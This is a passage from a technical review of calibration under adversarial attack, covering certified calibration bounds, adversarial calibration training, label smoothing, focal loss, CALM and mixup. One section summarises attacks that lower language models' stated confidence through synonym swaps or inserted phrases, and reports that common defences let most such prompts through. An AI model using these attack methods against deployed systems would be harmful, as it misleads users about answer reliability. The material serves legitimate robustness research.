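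CAAT was worse calibrated than ordinary adversarial training under this attack, although its accuracy was about five points higher. If the adversary had to target confidence, CAAT should have been better calibrated. The calibration gap was larger on two other datasets. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, ECE under attack was 7.9% with ordinary adversarial training and 26.4% with CAAT. On German traffic signs, it was 16.0% with ordinary adversarial training and 32.4% with CAAT.

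A likely explanation is that CAAT trains on easier examples. In a two-class problem, an adversary that must keep a right answer right can lower the probability of the correct class only to just above 50%, where the loss is about 0.69. An ordinary adversary can lower it further, for example to 10%, where the loss is 2.30. When CAAT raises the confidence of a right answer, the loss is lower than on the clean image, so the model learns almost nothing from that example. Obadinma and colleagues don't test this explanation.

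The two best defences in the table also have problems. AAA, short for "adversarial attack against attackers", alters the scores a model returns to mislead anyone who searches for perturbations by querying it. Raina and colleagues showed that, in text classifiers, a defence that only hinders the search can leave the model's weakness in place, and the same could be true of AAA.

Compression scaling had the lowest ECE under attack in five of six combinations of model and dataset. It assumes that the model is usually right, so that an attacker does most damage by lowering its confidence. But it raises low confidence whether or not the answer is right. The attack gives wrong answers high confidence and right answers low confidence, and if compression keeps the order of the bins, the wrong answers will still have higher confidence than the right ones. AUROC is designed to detect this kind of failure,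 which neither ECE nor KS measures. Compression scaling would also suit misspelt text poorly, because the model's low confidence there may be justified.

Obadinma and colleagues conclude that serious limits remain, and their results support this. Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean images but had no effect under attack. Two training methods meant to improve calibration or smooth the model's behaviour also made almost no difference. Three of the most robust CIFAR-100 models on a public leaderboard were steadier, but their ECE was already 14–19% on clean images and rose to 21–25% under attack. Even with compression scaling, ECE under attack was four times as high as on clean images.

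### What a calibration certificate guarantees

All these results depend on the attack, and a better attack might do more damage. Emde and colleagues instead tried to calculate the worst that any attack could do. They used Gaussian smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image (100,000 in their tests) and combines the classifier's outputs. For each image, this gives a radius within which no perturbation can change the answer. It also gives lower and upper bounds, $l_i$ and $u_i$, on the confidence under any perturbation up to a chosen radius $R$.

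The worst case for the Brier score follows directly. An attacker who can't change any answers does most damage by pushing the confidence of each right answer down to its lower bound and that of each wrong answer up to its upper bound. The certified Brier score is therefore

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[o_i\,(1-l_i)^2+(1-o_i)\,u_i^2\Bigr].$$

Suppose a model gives answers for ten images, each at 80% confidence, and eight are right. Its Brier score is 0.16. If the bounds allow each confidence to move between 70% and 90%, the certified score is 0.8 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.234. No perturbation up to the radius $R$ can raise the score on those images above 0.234, whatever method the attacker uses.

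The guarantee covers only images whose answer the method can certify at that radius, and it doesn't apply to larger perturbations. The bounds are estimated from random samples, and Emde and colleagues allow each one up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The radii are also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image allows a change of about 0.018 in each of its 3,072 values, or less than 5 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Heavier noise gives tighter bounds at large radii but a worse score at small ones. On ImageNet, the certified Brier score of lightly smoothed models roughly doubled between a radius of 0 and 0.25, while the score of heavily smoothed models rose by less than half.

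ECE is harder to bound, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. With the same ten answers, an adversary might move the right ones to 70% confidence and the wrong ones to 90%. If both values lie in the same bin, its average confidence is 74% and its accuracy is 80%, so the ECE is only 6 points, compared with 10 points if all ten answers were lowered to 70%. But if a bin boundary lies at 80%, the right and wrong answers fall into different bins, and the ECE is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42, or 42 points.

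The attacker must therefore choose bins and confidences together. Let $a_{im}$ be 1 if answer $i$ goes into bin $m$ and 0 if not, and let $z_{im}$ be its confidence there. The worst case is

$$\max_{a,\,z}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_{im}\,(o_i-z_{im})\Bigr|,$$

where each answer goes into exactly one bin and its confidence has to lie within both that bin and its certified bounds. This is a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers (the bin choices) and others need not be (the confidences). Emde and colleagues solve it approximately by updating one group of variables at a time. Their solver found calibration errors up to about 20 points larger than a simpler gradient-based search did. But it may still miss the largest one, so the result, which they call the approximate certified calibration error, is an estimate of the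 worst case. Only the certified Brier score is a proper upper bound.

### Adversarial calibration training

Emde and colleagues then trained classifiers on these worst cases. They started with smoothed classifiers that had already had ordinary adversarial training. For each batch of images, they searched for small perturbations that maximized either the Brier score or the calibration error, then updated the model with the usual loss on the perturbed images. They continued for ten passes through the training data.

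The Brier score is an average over images, so the Brier adversary can treat each image separately. ECE depends on which images share a bin, so the calibration-error adversary has to alternate between changing the perturbations and reassigning the images to bins. This extra work made training only about 3% slower than ordinary adversarial training.

The table gives the approximate certified calibration error (%) of the best CIFAR-10 model from each kind of training. All the models have nearly the same certified accuracy, the share of images a model is guaranteed to classify correctly at that radius.

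| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary adversary | Brier adversary | Calibration-error adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86 | 10.90 | 9.97 | 10.06 |
| 0.20 | 74–78 | 27.83 | 27.07 | 27.22 |
| 0.50 | 56–59 | 49.30 | 41.32 | 42.16 |
| 1.00 | 35–38 | 56.36 | 52.13 | 47.08 |

Targeting calibration helped at the two larger radii and barely reduced certified accuracy. This is better evidence for the view than the CAAT results. The results may differ because these models already had ordinary adversarial training, so the new adversary added to it instead of replacing it. Another possible reason is that the training objective limits only the size of a perturbation and doesn't require the answer to stay the same. Both methods train the model towards full confidence in the correct class, unlike confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which teaches a model to be unsure about attacked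 images.

However, the improvement is largest at a radius of 1.0, where the guarantee is weakest. There, the calibration-error adversary lowered the certified Brier score from 0.36 to 0.25. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 50% would also score 0.25, however many answers were right, and no attacker could make its score worse. At a radius of 0.5, the best score was 0.19, down from 0.29, which is better than that model would score.

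The comparison also favoured the new method somewhat, because Emde and colleagues tried 16 settings of each new adversary on every starting model and reported the best results. They found that more training with the ordinary adversary did not do as well. The improvements were consistent on three other sets of small images, but only 1–2% on ImageNet.

It isn't obvious why the Brier adversary should help. With two classes, the same perturbation maximizes both the Brier score and the usual loss, since both rise whenever the correct class loses probability. With ten classes, the two adversaries should still often choose the same perturbation. The calibration-error adversary differs more from an ordinary one. If a group of answers is underconfident, it may lower the confidence of the wrong answers as well as the right ones, which an ordinary adversary has no reason to do.

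### Defences for stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, studied the problem in language models. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, both now several generations old, on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, and checked some results on the larger Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o.

Attacks that did not target confidence hardly changed it. Sentences altered to make sentiment classifiers fail lowered the models' accuracy, but stated confidence fell by 5% at most. This is a calibration fault, because confidence should fall when accuracy does, though Obadinma and Zhu describe it as robustness. Stated confidence seems to have been steady because it depended very little on the question's content. When Obadinma and Zhu removed the most important words from a question one after another, average confidence stayed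 within 15% of its original level, even with most of the question gone.

Attacks that targeted confidence had more effect. One that replaced words with synonyms lowered stated confidence on 29% of questions, by an average of 18.5 points where it worked. It also changed 22% of the answers that had been right, so the effect was much less confined to confidence than in image classifiers, where confidence changed while the answers stayed the same.

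Obadinma and Zhu then tested four common defences on Llama-3-8B against phrases that lower a model's confidence when inserted into its instructions. Paraphrasing rewords the prompt before the model answers it. SmoothLLM randomly changes the prompt to try to disrupt harmful wording. The other two, a filter for improbable text and a screening tool called LLM-Guard, try to reject suspicious prompts, but in most cases they let the majority of the harmful ones through.

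The first two defences often made confidence less stable. The table shows how far average stated confidence moved from its original level, in percentage points. Each figure is the average size of the change, whether a rise or a fall, over nine combinations of dataset and prompting method.

| Defence | Change without an attack | Change under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.9 |
| Paraphrasing | 6.1 | 12.0 |
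| SmoothLLM | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Both defences moved confidence more on harmless prompts than the attack did on an undefended model. Paraphrasing raised average confidence by 24.8 points in the worst case without an attack. In the worst case under attack, on medical questions, confidence was 34.5 points below its original level. SmoothLLM changed the stated confidence on 72% to 100% of harmless prompts, depending on the combination.

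Obadinma and Zhu sum up such defences as "largely ineffective or counterproductive". That is fair if the aim is to keep confidence stable. These figures don't show whether the defences also harm calibration, since lowering an overconfident model's confidence could bring it closer to the model's accuracy. Because none of the four defences changes the model itself, the results also don't show whether training language models against an adversary that targets confidence would work.

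### From pixels to words

Such training would first need a substitute for the perturbation radius, because words can't change in tiny steps as pixels can. Obadinma and Zhu instead accept an altered prompt only if its measured similarity to the original meets a threshold. This is a weaker safeguard than a small radius is for images. "Which drug raises blood pressure?" and "Which drug lowers blood pressure?" differ by one word and may score as very similar, but they have different answers. If the adversary could make that change, the model would be trained on wrong labels. Lowering the threshold made the attacks only slightly more effective, so its exact value may matter less than whether the edits preserve the answer.

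Certificates are even harder to transfer to text. The formula for the certified Brier score would work unchanged, because it needs only a fixed answer and bounds on its confidence, but those bounds are hard to get. Gaussian noise can't be added to a word, and a bound for noisy embeddings wouldn't show which typed edits it covers. Developers could instead list the permitted edits, but they couldn't check every combination. A 20-word question with five permitted synonyms for each word has $6^{20}$ versions, nearly four million billion. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and running a large language model on that many copies of each question would also be very expensive.

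Training without a certificate looks more feasible, at least for token-probability confidence. FreeLB perturbs embeddings to raise the usual loss, and a developer could make it raise the Brier score or a batch's calibration error instead. Stated confidence is harder to target because the model writes it as text, so the adversary can't simply follow a gradient from the number back to the input. The synonym attack took 11 rounds on average when it succeeded, and an adversary like it would have to repeat that search throughout training. A brief search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found attacks on the confidence of language models but no method for training against such attacks, though the search was too narrow to rule one out.

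## The view that softer losses are enough

The simplest proposal is to soften the training loss, without using an adversary or perturbed data. Its proponents blame overconfidence on the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct answer. This loss keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1, so training keeps pushing the logits apart even when the model already gets every training example right. A softer loss weakens or stops this push, which should make the model less confident on all inputs, including misspelt and edited ones, without developers having to guess which perturbations users will produce.

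### Three ways to soften the loss

Label smoothing changes the target. With $K$ classes and a smoothing rate $\alpha$, the target for class $k$ is

$$y_k^{\text{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and three classes, the correct class has a target of 0.933 and each wrong class 0.033. The loss is $-\sum_k y_k^{\text{LS}}\ln s_k$, where $s_k$ is the model's probability for class $k$. If the two wrong classes share the remainder equally, this loss is 0.29 at a confidence of 93.3%, 0.36 at 99% and 0.51 at 99.9%. Ordinary cross-entropy falls over the same range, from 0.069 to 0.001. So label smoothing pushes confidence back down once it passes the target.

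Focal loss keeps the original target but shrinks the loss on examples the model already handles well:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p.$$

With an exponent $\gamma$ of 3, focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of an example at probability 0.9 by $0.1^3$, or a thousandth, and that of an example at 0.5 by an eighth. The uncertain example's loss is therefore about 820 times the confident one's, compared with 6.6 times under cross-entropy. For any single example the loss is still lowest at probability 1, so focal loss weakens the push towards certainty but doesn't reverse it.

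An entropy penalty rewards the model for spreading its probability:

$$L_{\text{entropy}} = -\ln p - \beta H(s), \qquad H(s) = -\sum_k s_k\ln s_k.$$

With three classes, the entropy $H$ is 1.10 when all the probabilities are equal, 0.39 when they are 90%, 5% and 5%, and 0.06 when they are 99%, 0.5% and 0.5%. The confidence that minimizes the loss depends heavily on the weight $\beta$. It is 99.99% when $\beta$ is 0.1, which is hardly a restriction, and about 68% when $\beta$ is 1.

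*The Devil is in the Margin* (Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2021) shows that these losses are closely related. Label smoothing amounts to cross-entropy plus a penalty on the distance between the model's output and the uniform distribution. Focal loss is never smaller than cross-entropy minus $\gamma$ times the output's entropy, so minimising focal loss also favours higher entropy. All three losses push the logits closer together, which, taken to the limit, would give every class the same probability.

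Suppose a model with two classes cannot distinguish between certain texts, and 90% of them belong to the first class. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest on average when the model gives the first class a probability of 90%. The probability that minimizes the loss falls to 86% with smoothing of 0.1, 88% with an entropy penalty of weight 0.1, and 65% with a focal exponent of 3. The softer losses train a model to be underconfident, so they improve calibration only if it would otherwise have been overconfident by a similar amount.

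Liu and colleagues proposed a gentler version that penalizes a gap between the top logit and another one only if it exceeds a margin $m$:

$$L = -\ln p + \lambda\sum_k\max\bigl(0,\;\max_j l_j - l_k - m\bigr),$$

where $l_k$ is the logit of class $k$. With three classes and a margin of 4, the penalty is zero until confidence passes about 96.5%. They tested it mostly on image models, plus one classifier of newsgroup posts.

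### Early results on unfamiliar datasets

The first evidence for text comes from small classifiers such as BERT. Desai and Durrett trained BERT and RoBERTa with and without label smoothing of 0.1, which in their variant gives the correct class a target of exactly 0.9. They then tested the models on datasets from other sources. MNLI tests inference between sentences, TwitterPPDB tests whether two tweets mean the same thing, and HellaSWAG tests whether a model can choose the right continuation of a text. The table gives ECE as a percentage. They tuned the temperatures on held-out data from the training domain.

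| Model and test | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, then temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 7.03 | 3.61 | 3.74 |
| BERT, TwitterPPDB | 8.51 | 7.15 | 6.30 |
| BERT, HellaSWAG | 12.62 | 12.83 | 5.73 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 |
| RoBERTa, TwitterPPDB | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 |
| RoBERTa, HellaSWAG | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 |

Smoothing improved on the ordinary loss in five of the six rows, but on temperature scaling in only three. It did best under the most severe shift, HellaSWAG, where RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 42% from 82% on its training domain and smoothing removed more than four-fifths of the calibration error. Smoothing made calibration worse on MNLI, where RoBERTa still got 79% right, and on test data from the training domains. A roughly fixed reduction in confidence would produce this pattern, because a reduction large enough for HellaSWAG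 is too large for a milder shift.

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022) compared five losses for fine-tuning BERT: cross-entropy, the Brier score, focal loss, label smoothing and MMCE, a penalty that approximates calibration error in a form suited to training. They fine-tuned the model on film reviews, sentence inference and sentence continuation, then tested each version on the same kind of data and on a different dataset for the same task. Focal loss, label smoothing and MMCE gave better calibration overall than cross-entropy and the Brier score.

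Xiao and colleagues recommended focal loss, which had competitively low ECE on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets in all three tasks. They set its exponent to 5 when the correct class had a probability below 0.2 and to 3 otherwise. Label smoothing had higher ECE on the familiar data than on the unfamiliar data.

Xiao and colleagues also checked whether confidence was lower on unfamiliar texts, which matters more for perturbed inputs. They found the confidence level that 95% of the unfamiliar texts fall below, then measured the share of familiar texts that also fall below it. A model that was reliably less confident on unfamiliar texts would score near zero. Focal loss scored lowest, but every loss scored fairly high on film reviews and sentence inference. They suggest that the models may have remained accurate on the new data, in which case there would be little reason for their confidence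 to drop.

### Label smoothing under word substitution

Yang, Dan and colleagues (*In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, 2022) perturbed their test texts, which neither of the previous two studies did. They attacked BERT classifiers with programs that swap words for synonyms or other plausible replacements until the classifier's answer changes. They used a very strong smoothing rate of 0.45, which gives the correct class a target of 77.5% when there are two classes.

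On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, smoothing barely changed accuracy on unaltered sentences (91.97% without it and 92.09% with it). The TextFooler attack flipped 96.4% of the ordinary model's correct answers and 88.9% of the smoothed model's. Average confidence in the flipped answers was 78% for the ordinary model and 64% for the smoothed one. With a more usual smoothing rate of 0.1, the attack flipped 94.4% of correct answers and average confidence in them was 74%, so most of the effect depended on the stronger setting.

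Yang and colleagues correctly conclude that smoothing reduces overconfident errors, but, as in the image studies, the reduction may only reflect lower confidence in everything. With a target of 77.5%, a smoothed model that gets 92% of clean sentences right may well be underconfident on them by more than ten points.

The figures allow a rough estimate of calibration on the attacked sentences. With two classes, the model's confidence in its answer is between 50% and 100%, which limits how much the few remaining correct answers could affect the estimate. The ordinary model must have been overconfident by 74 to 76 points on average, and the smoothed model by 51 to 57. Smoothing therefore gave a larger improvement than PGD or ASCC training did in Raina and colleagues' experiments, though those used a different dataset and attack. The smoothed model is still wrong on about nine in ten of the attacked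 sentences, with confidence above 60%.

The effect of smoothing on attack success varied widely. The success rate of SemAttack, which uses the model's gradients, fell from 94% to 36% on restaurant reviews, while TextFooler's fell only from 96.5% to 96.2% on SNLI, a sentence-inference test. One attack on ALBERT, another relative of BERT, succeeded more often after smoothing (65%, up from 60%). Some of the larger gains may come only from making the attack's search harder, and Raina and colleagues' repaired attack would show whether they do.

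### Smoothing in instruction tuning

Large language models choose from tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens at every step, so smoothing spreads probability much more thinly for them than for models with few classes. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and smoothing of 0.1, the correct next token has a target probability of about 0.9 and every other token has one of about 0.0000008.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, applied label smoothing to instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They tuned three models on three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing, and measured confidence from token probabilities on clean multiple-choice questions. The table gives the results on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, after tuning on the Tulu3Mixture dataset.

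| Model | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, smoothed (%) | ECE, ordinary (%) | ECE, smoothed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0 | 60.3 | 9.6 | 2.8 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 65.1 | 64.6 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 53.3 | 53.1 | 34.1 | 2.0 |

ECE fell in all 27 combinations of model, tuning data and test, and accuracy never changed by more than about a point. Two of the combinations have identical figures, probably from a copying error. The tests differ from the tuning data, so this is also some evidence that calibration improves on unfamiliar material, but Huang and colleagues didn't perturb the questions.

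They found a limit too. Smoothing helped an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 model clearly, but much less at 3 billion parameters and less again at 1 billion. Their explanation concerns how confident a small model with a large vocabulary can become. The last layer computes the logits from a list of $D$ numbers, and if there is a limit on the size of those numbers and of the layer's weights, there is also a limit on the gaps between logits. They prove that for a large vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens the entropy of the output can't fall below a quantity that grows roughly as

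$$|V|\,e^{-\rho\sqrt{D}},$$

where $\rho$ stands for the limits on size.

When the gap between logits is limited, a larger vocabulary lowers the highest confidence a model can reach. Suppose, as a simplified case, that the top logit can be at most 10 above all the others. With three classes, the model can reach a confidence of 99.99%. With 32,000 tokens it can reach only 41%, and with 128,256 tokens only 15%, because the small probabilities of the other tokens add up. A loss that penalizes overconfidence doesn't help a model that can't become overconfident.

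Gemma2-2B fits this account badly. It has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and a small $D$ of 2,304, yet smoothing helped it more than it helped any other model in the table. Huang and colleagues point out that the model squashes its logits into a fixed range, and argue that this makes overconfidence easier. Their argument is puzzling, because squashing logits limits the gaps between them.

Smoothing also uses more memory in a language model than in a small classifier, because its loss depends on the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Compiled standard code used 16 GB to compute the smoothed loss and its gradients for 8,192 tokens with Gemma2-2B's vocabulary, compared with 8 GB for the ordinary loss. Huang and colleagues wrote code that reduced both to about 1.2 GB.

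### Choosing the softness automatically

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, start from models that have already learned from human preferences, a stage that often leaves them overconfident. Their method, CALM, resembles an entropy penalty but has no fixed weight. It gives every token $k$ its own temperature $\tau_k$ and offset $b_k$, so that the model's probabilities become

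$$f_k(x) = \frac{\exp(z_k/\tau_k + b_k)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/\tau_j + b_j)}.$$

Let $a$ stand for all these temperatures and offsets, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. CALM tries to solve

$$\max_a\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}H\bigl(f_{a,\theta}(x_i)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}L_{\text{train}}(\theta';a).$$

The first part raises entropy on $m$ held-out inputs and doesn't need correct answers for them. The condition that follows requires the model to fit its training data as well as it can with the chosen temperatures and offsets. Solving this exactly would take far too much computation, so CALM approximates it. It first trains a copy of the model for 20 steps to estimate how low the training loss could go. Then it updates the original model in the direction that raises entropy, adding a correction towards lower training loss whenever the entropy step alone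 would not bring the original's loss closer to the copy's. A run takes about two hours on one GPU, compared with ten minutes for label smoothing.

Jin and colleagues trained four models on general instructions and tested them on multiple-choice questions. The fixed penalty in the table is an ordinary entropy penalty with a tuned weight.

| Model | ECE before (%) | Temperature scaling | Fixed penalty | CALM | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy with CALM |
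|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 17.8 | 25.1 | 14.3 | 10.5 | 66.8 | 64.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.2 | 6.1 | 13.9 | 8.8 | 59.7 | 59.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5 | 27.4 | 21.0 | 8.2 | 59.8 | 51.6 |

Temperature scaling failed badly on Llama-3.1. The temperature fitted on the instruction data was 0.53, which raises confidence, but the multiple-choice questions needed 2.18.

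CALM looks better, but two of its four results are unreliable. Mistral-7B lost eight points of accuracy, and its ECE over three training runs averaged 14.9% with a standard deviation of 12.1. Llama-3.1's ECE varied almost as much. Jin and colleagues also tried up to 12 settings of CALM per model and appear to have chosen among them using the same ECE figures they report, which would make the method look better than it is.

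### The collapse on free-form questions

A second experiment used free-form answers. Jin and colleagues trained on PopQA, a set of questions about named people and things, and tested on 300 questions from TriviaQA. They drew 20 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share in the chosen group as the model's confidence. If the chosen group contains 14 of the 20 answers, confidence is 70%. ECE is computed from this confidence in the usual way, although it is neither a token probability nor a stated confidence. The table gives the result, semantic ECE, as a percentage.

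| Training | Llama-3.1 | Vicuna-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 5.1 | 14.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Fixed entropy penalty | 7.5 | 7.6 | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Label smoothing | 91.7 | 100.0 | 30.5 | 36.3 |
| CALM | 4.9 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |

CALM's average was 6.7%, against 8.5% for the original models, a difference too small to establish with 300 questions. With label smoothing, Vicuna-7B had an ECE of 100%, which is possible only if the model is fully confident in every answer and every answer is wrong. All 20 of its answers to each question must therefore have fallen into one group, and that group was always wrong. Label smoothing is designed to reduce confidence, but here it produced complete certainty, so the model must have stopped giving useful answers.

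This does not necessarily contradict Huang and colleagues, because the two groups tested different methods under the same name. Huang and colleagues smoothed every target by 0.1 and searched over four learning rates. Jin and colleagues used one fixed learning rate and an adaptive form of smoothing, in which the target for the correct answer equals the model's measured accuracy at its current level of confidence. If that accuracy is 30%, the target assigns 70% of the probability to wrong options. This is a reasonable way to represent doubt among four answer letters, but when the options are the 32,000 tokens in Vicuna's vocabulary, it teaches the model to write irrelevant tokens most of the time.

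The same adaptive smoothing worked much better when Jin and colleagues trained and tested on multiple-choice questions. Its ECE was 5.0% for Llama-3.1 and 5.1% for OLMo-2-7B, lower than CALM's 17.5% and 8.6%. The smoothed models still lost about 14 points on average across five general language tests, whereas Huang and colleagues' models kept their accuracy. This loss had begun before the switch to multiple-choice questions.

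Smoothing generally causes more problems for free-form answers than for multiple-choice ones. A multiple-choice test usually compares only the probabilities of the listed options, so it does no harm if smoothing moves some probability to irrelevant tokens. A model that writes its answer draws from the whole vocabulary at each step. If it matched a smoothed target of 0.9 exactly and sampled without a filter, a five-token answer would have no stray tokens 59% of the time, and a 20-token answer only 12% of the time. Real models may not match the target exactly, and many systems discard improbable tokens. Still, good multiple-choice results at a smoothing rate of 0.1 don't establish that the same rate is safe for written answers.

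The collapse is therefore weak evidence against standard label smoothing. The fixed entropy penalty is a fairer test of softer losses on free-form questions, because its weight was tuned and it didn't break the models. It made calibration worse on three of the four.

### Lower confidence on every input

Even a softer loss that works as intended does not directly teach the model which inputs are perturbed. Label smoothing softens the target by the same amount for every training example. Focal loss and the entropy penalty depend on the model's output, but if all the training text is clean, nothing teaches the model to be less confident about a misspelt question than about a well-spelt one.

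A uniform reduction in confidence therefore has the same limit as a single temperature. In the earlier typo example, it could move the 18-point gap from misspelt text to clean text, or split it into nine points on each, but it could not remove the gap. A developer could get much the same effect without retraining by setting the temperature higher than the value that calibrates the model on clean data.

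Proponents can reply that a softer loss need not lower confidence equally on every input. Ordinary training may push nearly all confidences so close to 100% that they no longer reflect how clear the input was, and a softer loss could keep confidence higher on clear inputs than on unclear ones. Focal loss's result on unfamiliar texts in Xiao and colleagues' comparison gives this some support.

Results from Yang and colleagues' strongest attack, which uses the model's gradients to choose word substitutions, count against this view. On film reviews, restaurant reviews and news articles, ordinary classifiers were 95% to 99% confident in the answers the attack flipped. Smoothing lowered those figures to 76%, 77% and 63%, but the training targets for a correct answer were 77.5% on both sets of reviews and 66% on the news. The smoothed models were therefore almost as confident in their wrong answers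 as they were trained to be in right ones. Confidence in the flipped answers fell far below the target only on SNLI, where it was 37% against a target of 70%.

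## The view that mixing training examples helps

Mixup also softens the training targets, but it changes the inputs to match. It blends two training examples and trains the model to divide its probability between their labels in the same proportion. Its proponents argue that a model trained only on separate examples with hard labels becomes nearly certain everywhere, even on inputs that fall between those examples. Training on blends should make confidence change gradually between examples. If an edit moves an input partway towards the wrong class, the model's confidence should fall.

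### A 70/30 blend of two sentences

Let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be two training inputs and $y_i$ and $y_j$ their labels, written as lists with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. Mixup trains on

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

For each pair, the program draws the share $\lambda$ from a Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution. An $\alpha$ close to 0 leaves nearly all examples unmixed, and a large $\alpha$ makes most blends close to half and half.

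Mixing two film reviews, "The plot drags badly" (negative) and "A warm, funny film" (positive), with a $\lambda$ of 0.7 gives a target of 70% negative and 30% positive. If the model gives "negative" a probability $p$, its loss is $-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$. This is 0.61 when $p$ is 70% and 1.39 when $p$ is 99%, so the loss penalizes near-certainty about the blend.

Words are discrete and can't be blended, so Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, blended their embeddings instead. For example, the first position of the blend holds 0.7 times the embedding of "The" plus 0.3 times that of "A", the second combines "plot" and "warm" with the same weights, and so on. Other versions blend hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model's later layers compute from the embeddings.

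Blending also lowers confidence on the original texts. Suppose the model blends hidden states just before the final linear layer that computes the logits. The blend's logits are then a blend of the two reviews' logits. If each review has a logit gap of $g$ in favour of its own label, the blend's gap is $0.7g - 0.3g = 0.4g$. A 70% probability requires a gap of 0.85, so $g$ must be about 2.1, which gives 89% confidence on each unmixed review.

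### Early evidence and a theoretical model

Thulasidasan and colleagues found that mixup improved calibration on several image datasets and, with small convolutional networks, on three text datasets. On images, an $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4 gave the best ECE, and larger values made the models underconfident. When they blended images but gave each blend the hard label of the nearer class, the calibration benefit disappeared, so the benefit depended on the soft labels and not just on the extra variety of inputs.

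In *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021) analyse a simple case in which two classes, labelled +1 and −1, form round clouds of points, and a linear classifier's weights are the average of the products $x_iy_i$. They prove that mixup with a suitable $\alpha$ lowers ECE when the number of parameters is comparable to the number of training examples, but that mixup raises ECE when there are far more examples than parameters. Fine-tuned language models have far more parameters than examples, so the first result seems more relevant to them.

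But the same model suggests a limit. If the two classes are equally common, replacing the examples with blends multiplies the weights by approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\bigr] = \frac{\alpha+1}{2\alpha+1}.$$

With an $\alpha$ of 0.4, the factor is 0.78. Confidence depends on $\hat{\theta}^\top x$, so this has the same effect as a temperature of 1.29. In this setting, mixup amounts to temperature scaling and can't treat clean and perturbed inputs differently. Deep networks aren't linear and may learn more from the blended examples.

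### Samples on and off the data manifold

Some points on a straight line between the embeddings of two texts may be unlike the embedding of any real text. In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) try to avoid this by staying close to the data manifold, the part of the embedding space that real texts occupy. They fine-tune BERT on artificial examples inside this region and teach it to be unsure about artificial examples outside it.

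To make an on-manifold sample, they take a training text $x$ and a random partner $\tilde{x}$. They search a tiny box around $x$ for the point $x'$ whose hidden features $h$ are most like the partner's, and move the label slightly towards the partner's label:

$$x' = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\delta_{\text{on}}} D\bigl(h(x'),h(\tilde{x})\bigr), \qquad y' = (1-\delta_y)\,y+\delta_y\,\tilde{y}.$$

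Here $D$ is a distance between features, $\delta_{\text{on}}$ is 0.0001 and $\delta_y$ is 0.1. If $x$ is a post about hockey and its partner is about space travel, the target becomes 90% hockey and 10% space. If both are about hockey, the target stays 100% hockey.

An off-manifold sample $x''$ lies 0.001 from the original text, in the direction that raises the loss. Adversarial training uses the same kind of step, but FreeLB teaches the model to keep giving the correct answer there, whereas Kong and colleagues teach it to spread its probability evenly over all the classes. The combined loss is

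$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[L\bigl(f_\theta(x),y\bigr)+\lambda_{\text{on}}\,\text{KL}\bigl(y',f_\theta(x')\bigr)-\lambda_{\text{off}}\,H\bigl(f_\theta(x'')\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where KL is a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the target and $H$ is entropy. Both weights are 1.

The six test datasets come from newsgroup posts, scientific articles and questions on Yahoo Answers. Besides ECE, Kong and colleagues measured whether low confidence can be used to detect the model's errors and, separately, foreign texts, meaning texts from another dataset or from classes left out of training. They flagged every answer below a confidence threshold and calculated the F1 score, which is high only if most flags are correct and few errors or foreign texts are missed. They averaged this score over 50 thresholds up to 50% confidence. The table gives means over the six datasets, and higher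 detection scores are better.

| Training | ECE (%) | Detecting errors | Detecting foreign texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.2 | 9.7 | 19.9 |
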